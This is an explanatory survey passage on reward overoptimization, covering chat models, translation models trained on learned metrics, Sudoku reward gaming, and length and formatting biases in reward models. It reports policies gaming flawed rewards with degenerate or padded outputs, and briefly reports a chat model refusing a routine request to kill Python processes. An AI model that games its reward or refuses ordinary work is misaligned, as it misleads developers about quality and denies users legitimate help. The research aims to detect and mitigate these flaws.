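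Later work has found curves of the same shape in other settings. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of them, and after about 150,000 samples, further gains in its score on that model no longer carried over to the other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern "remarkably consistent across different alignment methods and model sizes" and notes that it can begin before training completes one pass through its data. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they did not identify an explicit law for the effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

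### Recollections of early chat models

The best-known accounts of how overoptimized chat answers are worded come from practitioners. Lambert, who has trained chat models, lists habits that recurred in early ones. The models used stock phrases, such as an opening "Certainly!" or a reminder that the user was talking to an AI language model. They repeated themselves, hedged until the answer contained little information, doubted themselves, apologized too much and flattered the user. The list is a recollection without counts or reward scores, so it cannot show that a reward model favoured each habit.

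Useless answers from chat models of that period could also have causes other than overoptimization. In 2023 a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all Python processes on a server, a routine way to stop programs, and the model declined to recommend harming the processes. Critics called such behaviour "too much RLHF". Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training method, because developers had chosen training data that favoured caution and system prompts also played a part.

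The evidence for the apologies is firmer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology. The policy trained against it then produced apologies as its overoptimized responses. The reward model already had this fault when the policy's training began.

### A run from 2026

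Current models show similar behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks for 200 steps of 512 responses each. In one task, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, scored by a reward model based on clinical psychologists' judgements. In the other, it wrote short stories, scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences. The researchers tested the model separately on a public benchmark for each task.

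Both reward scores rose throughout training, while both benchmark scores peaked and then declined. The counselling score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the end, and the writing score from 58.9 to 54.8. Language models grade the counselling benchmark, so it is also an indirect measure of quality, but scores from a second grader fell similarly, from 3.85 to 3.54.

Baldo and colleagues also counted patterns in the policy's outputs on prompts it had not seen in training. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Replies became longer, and many ended with a question offering the patient two options. By the end of the writing run, nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

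As in 2020, the policy converged on a few features and used them for every input. Unlike the "Mallorca!" system, it did not repeat one identical output. The patterns that Baldo and colleagues describe are also ordinary English, unlike the Reddit summaries. The benchmark scores fell by only 7% to 9% from their peaks, which suggests that most of the text remained usable. Baldo and colleagues point out that opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, so the defect is often visible only when someone reads many replies together. Most of these outputs are overoptimized but not individually degenerate. The difference from 2020 may be due to a stronger starting model, a better reward model or a policy that had moved less far. The 2026 paper plots its scores against training steps, not KL divergence, so it is hard to compare how far the policies moved.

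Patterns also spread to text that the reward model never scored. The policy wrote a passage of reasoning before each story, and the share of these passages that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. A habit can therefore grow during training even if the reward model doesn't score it highly.

To counter the decline, Baldo and colleagues had another language model read 32 responses every five steps and write a penalty for any bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, and the writing score ended at 60.5. "Okay" still spread as before until the language model wrote a penalty specifically for it.

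They also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. Each new pair matched a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. Retraining barely changed the model's accuracy on test comparisons, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the retrained model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, but most of the bad habits were new. If a single rising trend had caused the first decline, correcting it should have prevented the second. The reward model seems more likely to have many separate flaws, as the counting argument predicts, although these flaws lie close to ordinary text rather than among strange strings.

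## Translation models trained on learned quality metrics

Overoptimization is easier to recognize in translation than in chat. Each test sentence comes with a human translation, and several metrics can score the same output, so it is easy to notice when one metric improves while all the others get worse. A single example can also reveal the problem, as when a sentence about politics is translated as praise for a hotel. Yan and colleagues used these advantages to compare six metrics as training targets.

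### The metrics and the training method

BLEU, the oldest of the six, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human-written reference. BERTScore matches the words of the two texts by comparing a language model's internal vectors for them. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are networks trained on people's ratings of translations, which BARTScore does not use.

BLEURT works much like a reward model. The first version, introduced in *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), takes the reference and the translation together as input. It was trained to minimize the squared difference between predicted and human ratings. Yan and colleagues used BLEURT-20, a later multilingual version. According to the project's notes, *BLEURT Checkpoints*, it was trained on about 430,000 rated pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition, and about 160,000 synthetic pairs.

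Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, started from the idea that a good translation is easy to generate from the reference. For a translation h with m tokens and a reference r, the score in the form that *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives is

BARTScore = (1/m) · Σₜ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, r),

where p is a probability from BART, a pretrained model that turns one text into another. This is the precision version. The recall version swaps the two texts and measures how easily BART generates the reference from the translation, and the F version averages precision and recall. Yan and colleagues used the F version for translation into English. For translation out of English they measured only the probability of the translation given the source sentence.

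To train on these metrics they used minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought from older translation systems to neural ones. The translation model first learns from human translations in the usual way. Then it generates candidate translations ŷ of each source sentence x, the metric compares them with the reference y, and training minimizes the risk

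R(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y).

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Δ is a loss, such as the metric's score with the sign reversed. The inner sum runs over all possible translations, which is far too many, so in practice it covers a small set of candidates. Shen and colleagues rescale the probabilities within this set so that they add up to 1:

Q(ŷ | x) = P(ŷ | x)^α / Σ_y′ P(y′ | x)^α,

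where α controls how strongly the distribution favours the most probable candidates.

In their example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the risk is −0.20 − 0.15 − 0.15 = −0.50. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, it falls to −0.83. The risk is lowest, at −1.0, when the first candidate has all the probability. The formula has no KL penalty, so nothing in it prevents the model from putting all the probability on a single string.

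Yan and colleagues trained models to translate English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish, with 12 beam-search candidates for each sentence. They tested UniTE with and without access to the source sentence. In each run, they took the checkpoint with the highest score on the optimized metric and measured how all the metrics had changed since ordinary training.

### One hotel sentence for a third of the test set

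Training on BLEURT or BARTScore ruined the translations in several translation directions. For each of these runs, the table shows the change in the metric used for training and the change in BLEU.

| Direction | BLEURT, when optimized | BLEU in that run | BARTScore, when optimized | BLEU in that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +14.96% | −100.00% | +92.15% | −100.00% |
| German to English | +0.36% | −1.27% | +39.02% | −99.68% |
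| English to Chinese | +28.97% | −96.77% | +88.89% | −100.00% |
| Chinese to English | +1.65% | −7.05% | +37.25% | −98.02% |
| English to Finnish | +2.19% | −51.22% | +83.08% | −100.00% |
| Finnish to English | +0.29% | −3.67% | +1.20% | −7.87% |

On a test set of 3,003 inputs, the English-to-German model trained on BLEURT produced one sentence 689 times and a version differing by one capital letter 386 times. Together they account for 36% of the outputs. The sentence says in clumsy German that the hotel's location was excellent and its staff obliging, then repeats both claims. It contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful", twice.

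BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues scored the hotel sentence against three unrelated references. It received 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against the letter "a" and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. They call such a sentence a universal translation because it scores high whatever the reference is.

They also measured the entropy of the outputs, which is low when a few sentences recur often. The human references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences. The collapsed model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the value for about 96 equally common sentences.

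The German-to-English model trained on BARTScore produced outputs that repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. The most frequent output repeats the word about 16 times. The second most frequent, which appears 137 times, repeats it about 10 times. The lengths differ, so the model did not simply repeat the word up to a fixed limit.

### Hotel reviews and generation probability

Yan and colleagues attribute the BLEURT collapse to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many similarly worded hotel reviews, such as variations on a clean and comfortable room, so a translation model can easily produce such sentences even when the source is about something else. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT does not penalize these sentences because its own training data come from the same corpus.

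The first half of this explanation accounts well for the wording and suggests how the sentence could get into the beam of candidates, where the metric could then favour it. But Yan and colleagues give examples of the reviews without reporting how many there are, and the corpus alone cannot explain when collapse occurs. The German-to-English model was trained on the same sentence pairs, yet optimizing BLEURT did it little harm. The English-to-Chinese model collapsed even though it was trained on a different corpus.

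The second half is weaker, because the WMT ratings that Sellam and colleagues used concern news, not hotels. The synthetic pairs for BLEURT-20 point to another possible cause. They were meant to provide both "perfect" translations, which copy the reference, and "catastrophic" ones, made of randomly chosen tokens. Such examples teach a network to give low scores to incoherent text, but not to a readable sentence on the wrong subject. If this gap is the cause, ordinary hotel reviews should also score high against unrelated references, which would be easy to check.

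BLEURT's accuracy on ordinary translations did not predict the collapses. *BLEURT Checkpoints* lists a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.520 for translation out of English and 0.228 for translation into English. The collapses occurred in translation out of English, where the correlation was higher, although the ratings may be noisier for some directions than for others.

Yan and colleagues trace BARTScore's suspected bias towards easily generated text to its method of scoring. An example with invented numbers shows how averaging over tokens can give a high score to text stuck in a loop. If BART gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.3, the average log probability is −1.20. In the loop, the first three tokens are improbable and together contribute −15, but each later token has a probability of 0.95 and contributes about −0.05. The loop's average is −1.29 after 12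 tokens, slightly worse than the translation's, but −0.30 after 60, and it approaches −0.05 as the loop gets longer. If the score were the sum instead of the average, each repetition would lower it.

The gains in the table fit this explanation. A log probability cannot exceed zero, so a 92% gain brings the score most of the way to its maximum. Gains of this size occurred only in translation out of English, where the score consists entirely of the translation's probability. In translation into English, half of the score is the probability of the reference given the translation, which a string of "Mallorca!" does not raise. If the two halves start out equal and only one can improve, the gain cannot exceed 50%. The two models that collapsed in this direction gained 39% and 37%.

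Yan and colleagues also trained a model on the recall version alone. It learned a universal suffix, which can follow a correct translation without lowering the score. The recall version measures how easy the reference is to generate from the translation, rather than how easy the translation is to generate, and extra words at the end do not interfere with that. The degenerate output therefore changed with the formula, as expected if the scoring method is responsible. Collapse is still not certain, since the Finnish-to-English model's BARTScore peaked after 550 training steps with a gain of only 1.20%.

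### Why COMET and UniTE did not collapse

Optimizing COMET or UniTE produced no universal translations in any direction. Yan and colleagues suggest that these metrics may be more robust than BLEURT, but they do not isolate the cause. All three rating-based metrics predict a number from text, so that design cannot explain why only BLEURT failed. COMET also reads the source sentence, which could help it recognize an unrelated translation, but UniTE did not collapse even without the source, so a metric does not need the source to avoid collapse. The pretrained model could matter, since COMET and UniTE both use XLM-RoBERTa and BLEURT does not, and so could the training data, which differs across the three metrics.

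In the English-to-German runs, COMET peaked after 550 steps and UniTE after 400 or 600, depending on the version, while BLEURT kept rising until step 5,750. Early in the BLEURT run, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE rose too. The optimizer found a way to keep raising the BLEURT score while moving away from real translations. It found no way to do this with COMET or UniTE, though a different search might.

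In English-to-German translation, BLEU fell by 15% when the model was trained to maximize COMET, and by 32% and 39% with the two versions of UniTE. Yan and colleagues think the translations kept the meaning but used different words from the references. They also warn that their method, which compares metrics with one another, cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on quality-estimation metrics, which judge a translation from the source sentence without a reference. They found that COMET can give bad translations high scores. In one experiment with English, Ukrainian and Czech, the reward was a quality-estimation metric from the COMET family. The reference-based COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 on average, while BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4 and many of the outputs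 were in the wrong language. UniTE could also be overoptimized when it judged translations from the source alone.

One of their examples is a Chinese heading about the rules for drinking Red Label whisky. The correct English translation received a reward of 2.84. A German translation received 4.58, and an English one that added five invented rules received 5.60.

Newer metrics have similar flaws. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested MetricX, which rates translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. Some models trained on such scores repeated the source sentence, even with a small KL penalty. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), models meant to translate into Chinese often wrote in other languages, and a large penalty for non-Chinese text prevented this.

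### Adding a second objective

Yan and colleagues tried two ways to stop the English-to-German collapse. One was to mix the risk with the ordinary training loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the human translation:

L = λ · L_MRT + (1 − λ) · L_NLL.

The NLL is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the human translation. A model that outputs the same hotel sentence for every input assigns almost no probability to the human translations, so its NLL is very high. The NLL term acts much like a KL penalty, except that it ties the model to human text rather than to its own earlier version. The best results came with λ at 0.6 or 0.4. At these values, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the rating-based metrics rose.

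The other method was to optimize two metrics together. In the collapsed run, BLEURT rose 15% while BERTScore fell 107% and COMET fell 435% (a fall can exceed 100% because these scores can turn negative). The hotel sentence is therefore no longer the best output once either of the other metrics is part of the target. Adding BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT brought the entropy of the outputs back to 11.55 bits. When COMET was added, the COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5%, slightly more than COMET rose when it was the only target. This protection depends on the two metrics having different flaws. Results from He and colleagues suggest that a second metric from the same family might not have penalized a switch of language.

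### How a rare labelling error becomes the usual output

With a metric such as BLEURT, researchers have to guess which part of the training data caused a flaw. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* by planting the flaw themselves. They turned Sudoku into a text-generation task, in which a small model receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a 9×9 grid and writes the rest. The grid is valid if no row, column or 3×3 block repeats a number.

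The reward was a classifier trained on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, or 0.05% of all the training grids. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was right on 99.3% of the test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7.

The test could not reveal this because the test set, which was 5% of the data, contained about 25 of the mislabelled grids, and their labels were wrong in the same way. The classifier gained accuracy by accepting them. Every grid with a final 7 in the training data was labelled valid.

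A generator that learned only from the grids labelled valid, without reinforcement learning, completed 74.7% of grids correctly. With reinforcement learning against the classifier, the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the outputs were valid at any point in training. About 85% of the outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference solutions.

He and colleagues use a simpler training method, which makes it easy to calculate how a rare error can spread. In each round, their model generates eight candidate translations of each sentence and trains on the one that the metric scores highest. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains an error that always gets the highest score, and that the model learns to reproduce the selected translations exactly. The chance that at least one of eight candidates contains the error is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%, so that is the share of outputs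 with the error after the first round. Repeating the calculation gives 6% after the second round, 40% after the third and 98% after the fourth.

He and colleagues saw the same pattern in real training, though less cleanly. Translations with the wrong length or language stayed rare through the early and middle stages, then surged. When they excluded translations with these errors from the winners, BLEURT in the Ukrainian and Czech experiment rose from 59.4 to 65.9 instead of falling to 41.4.

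Pang and colleagues used an algorithm that makes an output more probable when its reward exceeds the recent average. This creates the same feedback loop, since each grid ending in 7 that earns a high reward makes another more likely. They used a KL penalty but chose its strength to maximize reward, because they wanted to demonstrate the problem. A stronger penalty might have limited the spread of these grids.

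The Sudoku classifier reproduced a pattern in its labels, so the result does not depend on a trend that continues beyond the data. The pattern had a definite limit. The classifier rejected all 1,000 invalid sequences that ended in 7 but had fewer than 81 numbers.

### Accidental correlations and gaps in the data

A reward can fail in a similar way even when every label is correct. In a second Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the bottom row had a repeated number, so the classifier could do well by checking only that row. It reached 99.9% accuracy. Early in reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 133,283 grids with no repeated number in the bottom row, and 92.8% of them were invalid. The invalid ones received an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for valid grids, a difference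 too small to guide the policy.

Pang and colleagues found the same problem in real translation data. They trained a network on experts' error annotations to score each token of a Chinese-to-English translation. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error, and the network gave ellipses a score close to 1. The policy's total reward was the sum of the token scores, so each added ellipsis raised it by almost a full point. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis, and BLEU never exceeded 21.0, down from 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

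In another run, the policy favoured the token "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the experts' data and was free of error about 95% of the time. In one translation, 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. In a third run, the policy favoured "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that if developers banned one such token, the policy would learn to favour another.

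The remaining experiments concern text that the reward's training data do not cover, where the extrapolation argument applies. In the third Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. Reinforcement learning raised the reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the grids were valid. Numbers in a Sudoku are only labels, so a grid ending in 9 is no further from the data than one ending in 2. The high scores came from the large number of unfamiliar grids, as the counting argument predicts, not from how far those grids were from the data.

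The evidence is less clear for translation with a small version of BLEURT. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in the metric's rating data had repeats in more than 40% of their three-token sequences. Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English model on this metric and examined its translations of very long sentences. Repetition grew during training, even with a strong KL penalty. But highly repetitive translations had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with little repetition. The metric failed to discourage repetition but barely favoured it, so the loops may have come partly from the translation model's own tendency to repeat.

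The clearest extreme was very short output. Pang and colleagues trained a model to summarize several articles at once, with a reward for summaries that a classifier rated faithful to every article. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens, but after training, more than 90% of the model's summaries had two tokens or fewer, which is close to a corner solution. The classifier's ratings were not exactly wrong, since such short summaries contain almost nothing that could be false, but the reward did not measure whether a summary was informative.

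## Longer and more heavily formatted answers

Mild overoptimization leaves the text readable but exaggerates one surface feature, such as length, bold type or a favourite word. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) lists verbosity among the signs of overoptimization in ChatGPT. Length is a useful test of the extrapolation argument because it is easy to count and has a definite limit. If a reward model scores longer answers higher and extrapolates that trend linearly, a policy trained against it should keep writing until it reaches the token limit.

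### Score and length in three datasets

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public sets of comparisons and then trained policies against those reward models, all with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. In WebGPT, people chose the better of two answers to an open-ended question. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

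| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average answer in the dataset (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy's average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
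| Gain in average score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't arise from some prompts needing longer answers than others. They are surprisingly high, given that longer answers win only slightly more often in the labels. But a slight preference can produce a high correlation, because correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length rather than how steeply. If a reward model learned only that the longer WebGPT answer wins 55.7% of the time, it would score that answer about 0.23 points higher, the natural logarithm of 0.557/0.443. Length would then explain every difference in score, however small, and an optimizer could raise the score only by making answers longer.

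Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the reward models' scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the models learned little from them. When the models did make strong predictions, they mostly favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong.

### Separating length from other improvements

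To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each bin. The part of the gain that doesn't depend on length is

Σ_b w_b · ( average score after training in bin b − average score before training in bin b ),

where w_b is the share of all answers, from both models together, that fall in bin b.

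Suppose 100-token answers score 0 on average and 200-token answers score 1. If training raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90% without changing the scores within either group, the average score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but the gain at equal length is zero. WebGPT comes close to this case, since its policy gained 0.82 points overall but only 0.02 at equal length.

The WebGPT and Stack policies wrote so much more after training that few bins contained answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together on WebGPT. The first version of their paper gives the full results. The share of the gain at equal length was 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD, so the pattern held. The method counts everything that comes with length as an effect of length, including useful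 information that makes an answer longer.

### Where the growth stopped

On Stack, the trained policy's answers averaged 257 tokens against a limit of 256 (the count presumably includes an extra token), and some of the printed examples break off mid-sentence. Singhal and colleagues note that the policy tends to produce "unboundedly long outputs", so this is a corner solution, in which the token limit ended the answers rather than the reward or the KL penalty.

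WebGPT answers also came close to the limit. During training the policy could write at most 156 tokens, but when the researchers tested it with a limit of 256, its answers averaged 230, longer than any the reward model had scored from this policy. Presumably the policy had learned not to stop within 156 tokens and kept writing when the limit was higher. On this dataset, the stronger KL penalty reduced the average to 120 tokens, well below the limit.

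The RLCD policy's replies settled at an average of 94 tokens, far below either limit, and it is unclear why. Tripling the KL penalty changed the average only to 97, so the penalty does not seem to have set the length in any simple way. The score may level off or fall for longer replies, or the policy may have found other ways to raise the score.

Two of the three datasets thus fit the prediction that length grows until something outside the reward stops it. But the extrapolation argument depends most on its prediction about lengths far beyond the training data, and the length limits were too low to test that. The Stack answers ended up only 9% longer than the average answer in the reward model's training data, and the WebGPT answers 36% longer. A trend within that data is enough to explain this much growth.

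The direction of the trend also depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgements of harmlessness, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Training against it did not make answers longer, which makes sense because a brief refusal is usually harmless.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens:

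reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |.

The length-only reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, with L set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The experiment tests how much of the apparent improvement from a learned reward a policy can get from length alone. It doesn't test unlimited growth, because the reward falls when answers are longer than L.

A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the average answer length and the share of comparisons each policy won.

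| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length reward with KL penalty | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length reward without KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

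The formula did about as well as the learned rewards on all three datasets. The WebGPT and RLCD policies trained on it stopped short of their target lengths with the KL penalty and overshot them without it. Overshooting lowered the reward only a little during training. An RLCD reply cut off at 156 tokens still received 0.7 points, while one of 60 tokens received 0.5.

These results can be read as evidence against reward models or in favour of longer answers, and the second reading has some support. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while training on the length formula gave only 118 tokens but a win rate of 56%, so the annotators cannot have been judging by length alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive in order to write more. People often prefer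 longer answers too. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site and found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160.

Two WebGPT examples show that training against a learned reward can improve an answer or pad it. Asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy wrote seven sentences, adding safety concerns and medical conditions, and concluded that it was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort". Most of that answer is padding, but a reader has to read some of it to notice, and it is at most a borderline case of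 degenerate output.

### Attempts to hold length down

The researchers tried several changes to how they trained the policy and the reward model. The win rates below are against the policy from standard training, so 50% means equally good.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
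| Rewards rescaled by their recent average and spread | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Long answers left out of training | 127 tokens, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Penalty on length | Failed | Failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Comparisons balanced by length | Not run | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Mismatched answers added to the comparisons | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |

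"Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training. The length penalty was mild. An answer twice as long as the starting model's average lost one standard deviation of reward compared with an answer of average length. The penalty still stopped all progress on two datasets, which suggests that the policy had little to improve besides length. None of the changes to policy training brought length back to the starting model's level.

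To balance the reward model's data, the researchers discarded comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This removed the correlation between reward and length on Stack and WebGPT. On Stack, the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and better than those from standard training. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing, so an imbalance in the labels can't be the whole cause there. Longer answers may also tend to have other qualities that the labels favour, such as a willingness to help.

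The mismatched answers were good answers to other prompts, labelled as worse than even a rejected answer to the right prompt. Training on them made the reward model take relevance into account, and its scores' correlation with answer length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy. But only the WebGPT policy produced much shorter answers as a result.

### Length in current reward models

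Developers now select training comparisons to remove the preference for long answers, and some reward models have come to favor short ones instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and four newer ones near the top of a public ranking. They collected correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184. Then they had a language model lengthen the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answer.

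The older model was no better than chance at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones of ordinary length, but it often scored the correct solution higher once that solution was padded. Several of the newer models became less likely to score the correct solution higher after padding. Extra length lowers these models' scores when the content stays the same, so their highest-scoring outputs on such problems are unlikely to be at the token limit. The rewriting may have introduced other defects, and the result covers only mathematics, but it is the clearest evidence that a reward model's score can fall as length increases.

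Fein and colleagues also measured correlations between length and score across 64 answers to the same prompt. Their average size over the five models was 0.10, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, though the prompts and answers differed. Correlations across many prompts were higher, at 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 for one of the newer ones, but they are harder to interpret because some prompts call for longer answers and scores are not comparable between prompts.

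Penalizing length can create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the newer reward models and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level.

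A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the reward for confidence never changes. Suppose that length and expressed confidence follow bell curves among the starting model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of −0.4, so longer answers tend to sound less confident. Let the reward be length plus half of confidence, with a KL coefficient β of 1. The best policy then raises average length by 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and average confidence by 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1. If the developer removes length from the reward, the best policy has an average length 0.2 below the starting model's and an average confidence 0.5 above it, because it no longer favors long answers, which tend to sound less confident.

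Testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers would show only that it no longer depends on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine what the policy writes after it is optimized against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence of this kind.

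### Bold type, lists and emojis

Formatting is as easy to change as length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as separate biases and measures each with a simple count. To test such biases, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed a given format from answers that contained it, producing 200 pairs per format that differed only in that format. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about half the time. The table shows results for four openly available models.

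| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

All four models gave higher scores to answers with bold type, but they differed on emojis and links. These preferences seem to come from the particular data each model was trained on. FsfairX, for instance, gave lower scores to answers with emojis and exclamation marks, and the researchers found that its scores for most formats matched the patterns in its training comparisons. In 2024, Park and colleagues trained FsfairX further on data meant to remove other biases. The resulting model, OffsetBias, had a weaker preference for bold type but a stronger one for lists.

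Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with up to 71,600 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and removed every answer with bold type or lists. A reward model trained on the rest preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the preference rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% it was 77.5%, and doubling that share added only two points. When pairs favoring bold type made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%.

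The Sudoku classifier in the previous section learned its flaw from an even smaller share of bad labels. In both cases, the likely reason is that nothing else in the data contradicted the pattern. The added pairs were also an unusually strong training signal, because the two answers differed only in format and the reward model had no other difference it could use to fit the label.

The researchers next trained policies against a reward model with both preferences. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In the offline version of DPO, all the answers come from the starting model. In the iterative version, the policy writes new answers between rounds and the reward model ranks them.

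| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Win rate on a chat benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

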